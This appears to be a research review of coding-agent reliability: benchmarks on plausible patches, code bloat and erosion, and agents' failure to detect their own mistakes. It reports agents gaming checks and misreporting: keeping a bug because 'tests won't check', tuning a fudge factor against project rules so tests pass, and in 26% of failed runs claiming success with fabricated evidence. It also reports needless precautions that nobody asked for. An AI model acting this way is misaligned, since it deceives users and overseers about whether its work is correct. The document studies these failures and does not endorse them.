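Some false claims in successful runs cause defects that the tests miss. Researchers use the term "plausible patch" for a code change that passes the available tests but is still wrong. In another qutebrowser task, Qwen3.8 reasoned that the requirements "only ask" for one component to accept a new option, and it left the feature that used the option off by default. One test covered the missing behaviour, but the benchmark did not run it.

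Sometimes, unlike in the MenuGen case, the agent sees the problem and decides that it does not matter. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was adding a substitute for a JavaScript function that older browsers lack. It kept a line that could make the function appear as an extra item when a web page loops through a list, reasoning that "tests won't check".

Automated repair programs produced wrong patches that passed the tests before language models did. Wu and colleagues describe earlier programs that generated many small code changes and kept the ones that passed. Long and Rinard studied two of these programs and found that wrong changes that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Tests check only some of a program's behaviour, so code can usually pass them in many ways without doing everything the user needs. Those ratios don't apply to language models, which don't search blindly, but an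 agent that keeps editing until the tests pass can also stop at a wrong solution.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, used a much stricter check to measure how often this happens. They wrote a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark whose fixes average only 14 lines. A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what the code must do for every permitted input. In one task, a charting program cut off parts of some histograms. The specification requires the frame to contain every point of the drawing and touch the outermost point on each side. It covers every histogram, whereas a test tries only a few.

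About a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test broke the specification for some input. Some of these failures might not matter to a user. Ma and colleagues also used AI to write and audit the specifications, with the official fix as a guide, and Wu and colleagues warn that comparison with a reference solution can reject valid alternatives. Still, a quarter is a lot for small tasks with tests written by people. A project's maintainers may also reject a patch that is correct.

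Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1% when it received a correct specification. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the most common fault was that they covered only part of the required behaviour. Asking an agent to define success more precisely does not help if the agent leaves the same case out of the definition, just as a test with one email address would not have helped MenuGen.

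### Scientific software

In the Flipt case, the agent could have learned the truth by reading more code. Scientific programs can be harder to get right, because the correct behaviour may depend on facts about the world that the code does not contain. For example, a program that maps numbered brain regions onto the surface of the brain has to choose a label where several regions meet. Averaging is a standard way to combine neighbouring measurements, but averaging labels 2 and 4 gives 3, which may be the label of a region elsewhere in the brain. The program should use the most common label instead.

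This is one of the 119 tasks in *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which come from 98 projects in 20 fields. Each task has public tests that the agent can run and private tests that it never sees. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did best, averaging 96.6% on the public tests and 75.1% on the private tests. It passed all the private tests in only 47.9% of tasks. Some gap between 96.6% and 47.9% is expected, since an agent can keep working until the public tests pass, and a single private failure counts against the whole task.

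Xu and colleagues read the failed attempts and sorted them into four groups. The table gives the counts for two agents and the total for all eight.

| Why the attempt failed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| It used a wrong or incomplete scientific idea | 24 | 18 | 177 |
| It treated the visible symptom without finding the cause | 2 | 13 | 98 |
| It fixed one part of the program but not others that had to change with it | 21 | 21 | 211 |
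| It handled the case at hand but not others that follow the same principle | 11 | 19 | 153 |

The last kind of error can arise in a task about tropical cyclones. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific, so code that calculates wind damage correctly elsewhere can miss or misplace a storm there.

Missing scientific knowledge is the largest group of failures for Opus 5 but accounts for only 28% of failures across all eight agents. The most common failure, an incomplete repair, also occurs in ordinary software. However, the boundaries between the groups are blurred. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 48 incomplete repairs and only 6 failures to generalise, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 19 incomplete repairs and 23 failures to generalise. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers sorted the attempts, and they do not report how consistently they sorted them.

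If agents mainly lacked scientific knowledge, supplying it should help. Xu and colleagues added material such as relevant equations and expert diagnoses to 91 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 tasks with the material and 15 without it, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. After reading GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, the researchers suggested that the material sometimes led the agent to settle on a supplied explanation too early.

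### A physicist and an agent build CLAX-PT

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes in detail how an agent can get stuck on a wrong idea. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions as it built CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The tests used outputs from CLASS-PT, an established program, as the correct answers. Of the 15 problems Nguyen recorded, the agent solved ten by itself and two with a hint, while the other three needed a physicist. The ten it solved by itself were mostly mistakes in units, conventions or copied formulas.

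The worst problem took up 33 sessions. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the spacing of galaxies, and the movement of matter has since blurred it. In astronomers' maps, the amount of blurring depends on the direction relative to the line of sight, but the agent had chosen a design that could only represent the same blurring in every direction. Six of the program's nine outputs were wrong by 8% to 86%. The agent kept adjusting coefficients, but each change improved one output and made another worse.

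Nguyen told the agent that its design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, but it defended the design and kept making adjustments. It changed course only when Nguyen told it that the blurring depends on direction. It then rebuilt that part of the program in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%. In its first sessions, the agent had found both versions of the calculation in CLASS-PT, including the one with direction-dependent blurring, and had chosen the simpler one for a sensible reason. It never reconsidered whether that choice explained the failing tests.

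Two outputs were still slightly too inaccurate, so the agent added an adjustable number, α, to one of the formulas. It tried values between 0 and 1 and found that 0.27 brought every error below 1%. All the tests passed, and it saved the change. The project's written rules included "no fudge factors", but the agent treated α as an ordinary free parameter.

Nguyen asked what α stood for in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it came from neither. The number compensated for a fault only under the conditions used to choose it, so the program would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different properties. The fault came to light when setting α to zero pushed the errors back above 1%, not through the tests under varied conditions that the rules also called for. One term still used the old, uniform blurring. Three lines of code corrected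 this, and all nine outputs then passed without any tuned number.

Nguyen concludes that the agent could judge whether the numbers matched but not whether they matched for the right reason. That is a fair description of this project, but the evidence comes from one project with one supervisor, and Nguyen classified the problems partly from memory. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record gives little evidence of how often a physicist's own hunches would have been wrong.

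Agents can do very well in physics when each step can be checked. Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, used them for calculations about the strong force, which binds quarks together. These calculations split into steps that can be verified separately. Once an agent had completed one calculation, its instructions worked for similar ones, which then took a few hours and little effort from the user. Much of the work on CLAX-PT could also be checked step by step, and in those parts the agent usually found its own mistakes.

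## Why is the code longer and more complicated than it needs to be?

Coding agents tend to add code and seldom rework existing code. In a single bug fix, they leave about as much unnecessary code as human developers do, although they add many more tests. When they extend their own programs over several rounds, most programs become more repetitive, and more of the logic ends up in a few oversized functions. Instructions to write clean code improve the first version but do little to slow this decline.

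### Six kinds of excess

Complaints about "bloat" or "slop" cover several different faults. The examples in this table come from the online shop that rejects accented names.

| Kind of excess | Example |
|---|---|
| Needless abstraction | A general system for plugging in name checkers, with only one checker in it |
| Duplication | A second, slightly different copy of the name check for the checkout page |
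| Needless defensive check | Code that handles a missing name, although an earlier step has already rejected orders without one |
| Dead code | The old name check, still in the file although nothing calls it |
| Excess comment | "Check the name", written above a line that calls a function named "check_name" |
| Unrequested change | A new layout for the address form |

These faults can need opposite corrections, since duplication often means that the code has too little abstraction. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, by a programmer, describes both problems with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in Codex. The models commonly write two or three times as much code as the job needs, and they build functions on concepts that are hard to decipher. But they also write nearly the same helper function in several places, and give functions 10 to 20 separate inputs that belong together. Overreach,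 in the form of unrequested changes, made up about a tenth of complaints in real sessions.

### Kilo's test of Fable 5

Kilo, which sells a coding tool, gave Claude Fable 5 a small web shop with a deliberate bug. One page listed the products and another let an administrator add new ones. To save work, the list page reused a stored copy of its data for 60 seconds, so a new product did not always appear straight away.

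Fable 5 found the cause quickly. It labelled the stored data "products" and had the program discard everything with that label whenever someone added a product. Kilo's tester would have added one command that refreshes the product page. Labels are useful when product data appears on many pages, because the programmer doesn't have to remember every page, but this shop showed it on only one.

Kilo stresses that the fix was valid and that it would be "stupid" to generalise from this example. The test shows that needless abstraction is hard to judge, because the labels will have been the better choice if the owner later adds a home page with featured products. Kilo's main criticism is that the model didn't consider the smaller fix first. Kilo also quotes Anthropic's warning that its Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 models tend to create extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility nobody requested.

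### Precautions against failures that cannot happen

Defensive checks are easier to test because researchers can control whether the failure is possible. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pairs of tasks based on 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in each pair differ in one fact, such as whether the project's code rules out invalid input. The researchers checked whether agents still took the precaution when the facts made it unnecessary.

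They did so in 11.2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.7% with Claude Opus 5. The four GPT models fell between 18.2% and 25.5%. These figures include backups, repeated test runs and requests to reconfirm a decision, which may not add any code. The tasks closest to needless checks in code are those in which the project shows that a failure cannot occur. On these tasks, the eight models averaged 30.2%, and Opus 5 reached 48.7%.

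In that group, agents took the precaution only slightly more often (39.2%) when the failure was possible. They responded much better when the user's instructions stated a limit, such as how many times to repeat a test, which reduced excessive precautions from 78.5% of runs to 26.4%. Agents may therefore add needless checks partly because they miss or disregard what the existing code guarantees.

Ordinary tests rarely expose needless precautions, and about 93% of the runs that contained them still completed the task. Twenty developers rated 800 successful runs without knowing which model had produced them. They would have accepted the result unchanged in 38% of the runs with needless precautions and 78% of the runs without them.

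### How much of a single patch is unnecessary?

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. They split each patch into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They did the same with the human-written patches for those tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. On average, about 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of a developer's. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly add features, the extra edits were mainly code. Even so, roughly a fifth of both agents' and developers' code blocks were unneeded.

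The tests miss some behaviour that matters, so the researchers also tried a stricter measure that counted a block as needed if it made the program behave more like the developer's version. On that measure, developers were 4.5 percentage points ahead on SWE-bench Verified, though using their patches as the standard gives them an advantage. The researchers work at Microsoft, which owns the coding agent they tested, GitHub Copilot CLI.

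Forgotten debugging code explains very little of the unneeded code that agents wrote on SWE-bench Verified. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging, and agents wrote most of the rest as part of the fix. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed, 89% changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error on some inputs.

### What happens when agents extend their own code

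An agent that fixes a bug in an established project works within a structure that people designed. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, published in March and revised in May, had agents design whole programs and then live with their designs. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. One problem asks for a tool that searches code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or text patterns.
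2. Add support for JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code.
4. Add more selective rules and automatic corrections.
5. Add support for Go, Rust and Java.

The instructions describe only what the program must do and leave its internal design to the agent. At each checkpoint, the agent receives its previous code and the new requirements, but not the earlier conversation. Hidden tests then check the new features and all the old ones. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version has to rewrite much of it for the second and fifth checkpoints.

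None of the 15 models tested completed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed the tests of core features at 66.8% of checkpoints, so most of its programs did the main job but failed on details or broke older features.

### Measuring structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measured how tangled the programs became using cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if", loop or similar decision adds 1. The researchers combined this with length to give each function a "mass":

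mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root gives length less weight than complexity. Structural erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and five 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20. Erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67. If an agent adds a feature to the large function, bringing it to 144 lines and a complexity of 26, its mass becomes 26 × 12 = 312. Erosion rises to 312 ÷ 412, or 0.76, although the small functions have not changed.

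Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as an unnecessary check for an empty list. Neither measure accounts for whether the program works.

Both measures are rough guides. Splitting a function with a complexity of 12 into two halves removes it from the erosion count, even if the reader still has to follow the same logic. Duplication can also be deliberate. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.45 because it keeps separate files for each family of models.

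### How quickly the programs got worse

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In a problem called "forge", Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function that grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Its complexity rose from 13 to 92, and its mass from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the end, the agent had replaced that tool with handwritten code containing two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

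The code grew more verbose almost entirely because agents repeated structures they already had, as programmers had complained. Duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of other wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects written by people. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the human projects. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects with enough history to compare, and verbosity rose in 68%, though usually by much less than in the agents' programs.

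Different working conditions may explain part of the gap. The agents built small programs from scratch. They were told in the prompt that they only needed to meet the specification, and nobody reviewed their work. The human projects were maintained software, some with millions of lines of code.

GPT-5.5 wrote cleaner code than the four Claude models. It averaged 0.49 for erosion and 0.32 for verbosity, while they ranged from 0.70 to 0.76 for erosion and from 0.43 to 0.48 for verbosity. But another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Codex, scored 0.73 for erosion and 0.50 for verbosity.

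### What instructions about quality change

The researchers tried two other prompts with three GPT models. The "plan-first" prompt was an instruction to plan, write a simple solution and then tidy it. The "anti-slop" prompt listed faults to avoid, such as unusual defensive checks, trivial wrappers and oversized functions. The table compares the anti-slop prompt with the basic one.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully passed |
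|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

Erosion fell by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%, so the "up to a third" in the paper's abstract understates the effect on erosion. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's programs were less eroded than the average human project.

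But the programs still deteriorated at about the same rate, an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only combination that improved from start to finish. The prompt's wording may have contributed to the decline. After the first checkpoint, it included the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features", which discourages the redesign that might have stopped the deterioration. However, the plan-first prompt included an instruction to tidy up every time, and the programs still declined. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), a November study, got better results on this benchmark by showing agents complexity measurements as they worked.

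The two prompts raised costs by about 12% on average and may have made the programs less reliable. GPT-5.5 fully passed 29 checkpoints with the basic prompt and 18 with the anti-slop prompt. Each figure comes from one run through the benchmark, so chance may explain some of the difference.

### Scores for newer models

By late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel's *SlopCode Bench* page included several newer models. Snorkel, an AI data company, helped fund the benchmark. A model's effort setting controls how much it reasons as it works.

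| Model and effort setting | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 0.75 | 0.36 | 13.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% |
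| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% |
| Average human project | 0.34 | 0.19 | |

The newer models have improved more on verbosity than on erosion. At its extra high setting, GPT-6 Astra writes code that is less verbose than the average human project but more eroded than GPT-5.5's. The leaderboard describes more wasteful patterns than the paper does, so small differences in verbosity between older and newer models may not mean much.

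More reasoning went with cleaner code for all three models that Snorkel lists at two effort settings. At extra high effort, however, Opus 5.5 cost $4.17 per checkpoint, compared with $0.99 at medium, and passed slightly fewer checkpoints. By contrast, Jozefiak (2026), in *I Maxed Out Fable 5 and Regretted It*, reports that Fable 5 at maximum effort rewrote files he had not asked it to touch and turned a two-line fix into a redesign. Both results could be right, because rewriting helps when an agent is responsible for the whole program but annoys a user who wanted two lines changed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, found no study that directly measured whether longer reasoning produces longer code.

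Low erosion and verbosity are also not the same as good design. GPT-5.5 compared well with Claude models on both measures. But on Senior SWE-Bench, another benchmark on Snorkel's site, it solved 56.8% of tasks, and only 15.9% when solutions also had to satisfy a judge of design taste. Fable 5 fell less, from 46.5% to 29.1%, according to Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*.

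### Agents' code in real projects

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, September 2026) looks at what happened to agents' code after it was added to public projects. It covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025.

Claude Code's additions had the most branches per line and the deepest nesting, with a median of four levels compared with three for people and the other agents. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people and 61 to 96 for the other agents, so it may have been working on larger tasks. Comments made up about 8% of the added lines in Claude Code's median pull request and 6.5% in Copilot's. The median pull request by a person, Codex or Devin added no comments.

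Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found no general maintenance burden from agents' code. Claude Code's changes needed a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people's changes. Most of that gap arises because Claude Code's pull requests were larger, as the raw number of later commits was negligibly lower. Projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's, while the other three agents were close to the human rate. The study identified reversals from commit messages in the history of each change's main file, so it may have counted some reversals of other work. People may also have given agents easier tasks, and a poor design may take longer than 90 days to cause trouble.

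*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects for longer. It compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not, to estimate how much of each change was due to Cursor.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Total complexity, on a measure that also penalises nesting, rose by 41.6% and stayed higher. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30.3%. Duplication did not change significantly, unlike in SlopCodeBench.

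Much of the added complexity came from the projects having more code. After allowing for size and growth, He and colleagues found about 9% more complexity than in comparable projects without Cursor. That is much less than 41.6%, but it suggests that the code was more complicated as well as longer. The projects used models that are now well out of date, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools.

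Developers also added lines of code more slowly after complexity rose. But the researchers calculated that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's benefit, far more than the increase they observed. They think some developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

### Does complexity still matter?

Some programmers argue that needless complexity in code no longer matters. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* reports their slogan, "source code is the new assembly code". Programmers rarely read assembly code, the low-level instructions for a computer, because a program called a compiler produces it automatically. If agents write, explain and rewrite all the source code, people may not need to read that either.

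The best evidence for this view comes from *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026). Trivedi and Schmitt used agents to make messier copies of three clean projects and cleaner copies of three messy ones, without changing what the software did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks, ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. This main result goes against the interest of their employer, SonarSource, which sells tools for keeping code clean.

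Messy code did take the agent more work. On the cleaner versions, it read about 7% less text, wrote 8.5% less, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. But the effect varied. Breaking up two very large functions reduced the text the agent read in one task by 35%, while extra helper functions in another project increased it by 8%.

SlopCodeBench found similar results. A program's erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with its success at the next (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with cost (0.17). The program's length predicted cost much better (0.50). *Metrics-in-the-Loop* suggests that benchmark programs may be too small for complexity to affect correctness. But the projects in Trivedi and Schmitt's study had between 26,000 and 137,000 lines, so small size cannot explain their result. However, their study tested only one model on single tasks and did not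 follow a project through years of changes.

The argument is weaker for rewriting. Karpathy's agent cut 1,000 lines to 100 as soon as he asked for something simpler, but *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes a case where an agent took half an hour to write a few hundred lines and four hours to shorten and simplify them under direction. Wang and colleagues found that agents' explanations of existing code are not fully reliable either.

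A coding agent also differs from a compiler, which follows fixed rules and so lets a programmer work from the source code and ignore the output. A request in ordinary language leaves many details open, and the code is often the only full record of how the agent settled them. If a block of that code hides an error on some inputs, the tests may pass whether or not the block is there, as they did for the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues found. A person or another agent simplifying the program then has to work out whether anyone relies on the error being hidden.

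## Can a model tell when it has gone wrong?

Models often can't tell when they have gone wrong. In a typical failed run, a coding agent makes the decisive mistake early and works for several more steps before any sign of trouble appears. When researchers ask models how likely a finished change is to be correct, most give estimates that are much too high, and barely lower for changes that fail than for those that work. At least one newer model is more cautious, and some experiments suggest that models have more information about their chances of being correct than their answers show.

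### How a failed run unfolds

A benchmark score shows only whether an agent succeeded. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench step by step to find out when runs go wrong. Agents in this benchmark type commands to complete tasks such as building a website inside an existing project or setting up a folder that several users share. Automatic tests then check the final state of the computer, regardless of how the agent reached it.

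Seven models, mostly from 2025 and including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 89 tasks in three scaffolds. The 21 combinations of model and scaffold passed between 19% and 45% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an analysis of each run. Two people then read the full record and settled the labels, which mark three points in every failed run.

| Point in a failed run | Meaning | Median step |
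|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The step that, seen in hindsight, determined that the run would fail | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent never got back on track | About 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output showing that something is wrong | About 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came about a quarter of the way through. Agents then had a median of only one step to recover, measured within each run, although the table may suggest five. In 39% of failed runs they had no steps to recover, while in 239 runs they had more than ten.

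In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project managed by Git, a program that tracks versions of files. At step 2 it searched for the project's folder and used the "cd" command to move into it. The move failed, but the command printed nothing, just as it does when it succeeds, so GPT-5 assumed it was in the right place. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and over the next 16 steps it wrote every page of the site there. At step 23 it tried to record the finished pages in Git, but got an error because the folder was not part of a Git project.

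The researchers placed lock-in at step 6 because GPT-5 never revisited its assumption after that. Lock-in describes only what the agent did, so recovery may still have been possible. At step 23, GPT-5 could presumably still have copied the pages into the right folder.

### False premises

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decisive errors by cause. In 57.9% of failed runs, the cause was an error of belief, meaning the agent ignored, forgot or misread necessary information that was available to it.

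| Cause of the decisive error | Group | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on a false premise | Belief | 30.7% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | Belief | 14.9% |
| Misread the output of a command | Belief | 4.4% |
| Carried on despite contrary evidence | Belief | 4.1% |
| Acted before making a basic check | Belief | 3.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | Competence | 24.0% |
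| Chose a reasonable approach but carried it out badly | Competence | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle outside its control | Environment | 8.8% |
| Other | Environment | 0.6% |

A false premise is a wrong assumption that an agent acts on without checking. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It began its command with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, and got an error because the computer had no program called sudo. Gemini concluded that it lacked permission, but it already had administrator rights and did not need sudo.

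Gemini's second command was to create the folder and, only if that worked, use sudo for the next step. The new error about sudo therefore meant that the folder now existed. Gemini missed this, created another folder in its home directory, and checked that the permissions on that one were right.

Errors of belief were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, accounting for 44% to 80% of failures. Both examples concern the agent's surroundings, which Wang and colleagues excluded from their count of false claims in agents' reasoning.

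The exact shares depend on judgement. The two annotators mostly agreed about causes, but they worked from an AI draft, which probably made agreement easier. Some errors could also fit either of two groups. For example, Gemini's mistake could count as a gap in knowledge, because an agent that knew more about stripped-down test machines might have expected sudo to be missing.

Newer models still differ in how often they check a request's premise. *sudo L7* (November 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can work like senior engineers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic ranks above it, passed 46.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Opus tended to investigate more deeply, but Sonnet more often confirmed that the premise was true before acting.

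### What agents do when they see an error

In Zhao and colleagues' data, the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Error messages and other visible signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But in 92% of successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal before it was too late, compared with 37% of failed runs.

Part of that gap may come from timing, because in many failed runs the first sign of the decisive error appeared only after lock-in, when a response would no longer count. Selection may also contribute, since runs in which the agent responds well are less likely to fail. Even so, agents in failed runs often had a warning in time and did not act on it.

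Only 18% of agents gave up soon after lock-in, the point after which a run could no longer succeed. Another 28% mostly ran checks that could no longer change the result, and 24% kept repairing the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps.

In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with fake evidence. About 84% of this fabrication began at or after lock-in, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is a reaction to failure rather than a cause. The timing follows partly from the definitions, since an agent that starts to fake a result has usually stopped trying to achieve it.

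*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the record of what had happened. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but an agent's admission of trouble seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success.

An outside observer also struggles to tell when a run has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run and asked whether it had already passed lock-in. When the model said it had, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the cases where lock-in had happened, or 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements. It rarely reported lock-in before it happened. Many of these errors are hard to spot in the record, so an agent's failure to notice them is less surprising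 than it looks in hindsight.

### Mistakes that nobody points out

The models in that study are now old, but much newer ones have similar trouble. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 requests based on the histories of real projects. The agent starts each request from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result.

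The agents completed about 95% of requests when they handled each one separately. In chains of requests, they ended with everything working only 51% of the time on average, and Opus 5.5 did best with 67%. Agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. The next request then started from broken code and was about twice as likely to fail.

Cuadron and Gupta also gave models finished code and asked whether it was correct. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

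When agents failed a task, the researchers told them only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the code. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When the message also named the failing test, they fixed between a quarter and a half. If the agents had already suspected specific mistakes and only needed a push to go back to them, the first message should have been enough more often.

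In other cases the agent had evidence that something was wrong. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) had nine models work through chains of larger requests, each with a time limit of two to four hours. While updating a project from Python 2 to Python 3.14, Claude Fable 5.1 judged 11 functions acceptable after a checking tool had flagged them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program produce an invalid number where the documentation required a zero. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

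While working on an email program, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two parts of a command to satisfy a test it had written itself, although the official standard in its workspace gave the correct order. Zeng and colleagues found that agents in successful runs more often checked their work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program.

### Calibration and discrimination

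Researchers can also ask a model directly how likely its work is to be correct. Useful answers need both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Discrimination is how well that confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level.

Suppose an agent attempts to fix ten bugs and four of the fixes work. If it gives every fix a 40% chance of working, its calibration is perfect, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which fixes to inspect. If it gives the four good fixes 95% and the six bad ones 90%, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor. The estimates rank every good fix above every bad one, but a rule that accepts everything above 80% would accept all six bad fixes.

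*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found this second pattern in code models, whose confidence could be useful for ranking their answers but unsafe to treat as the probability that an answer is correct.

### Predicted and actual success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) measured both qualities on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Three models wrote patches, and separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it and after it. The copies could read the project but could not run its code, so they had less evidence than an agent that can test its own work.

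| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models were badly calibrated. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. The models were also poor at telling successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

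| Model | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The errors were mostly overestimates of the chance of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful patches were below 30%.

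A model might favour its own work, so the researchers also had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches. Both models gave higher estimates to GPT's patches than to Gemini's, and both were overconfident regardless of which model had written the patch.

### What a finished patch does to confidence

Seeing the finished patch could raise a model's confidence sharply. One task involved adding a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting in another program and had nowhere to look it up. After reading the patch, the model raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

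Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent patch draws attention to whether the code looks reasonable and away from what made the task hard. After seeing the patch, average confidence rose by about three points for GPT-5.2-Codex and fell for the other two models. All three models became slightly worse at telling successes from failures, which fits the explanation, but with only 100 tasks, none of these declines was statistically significant.

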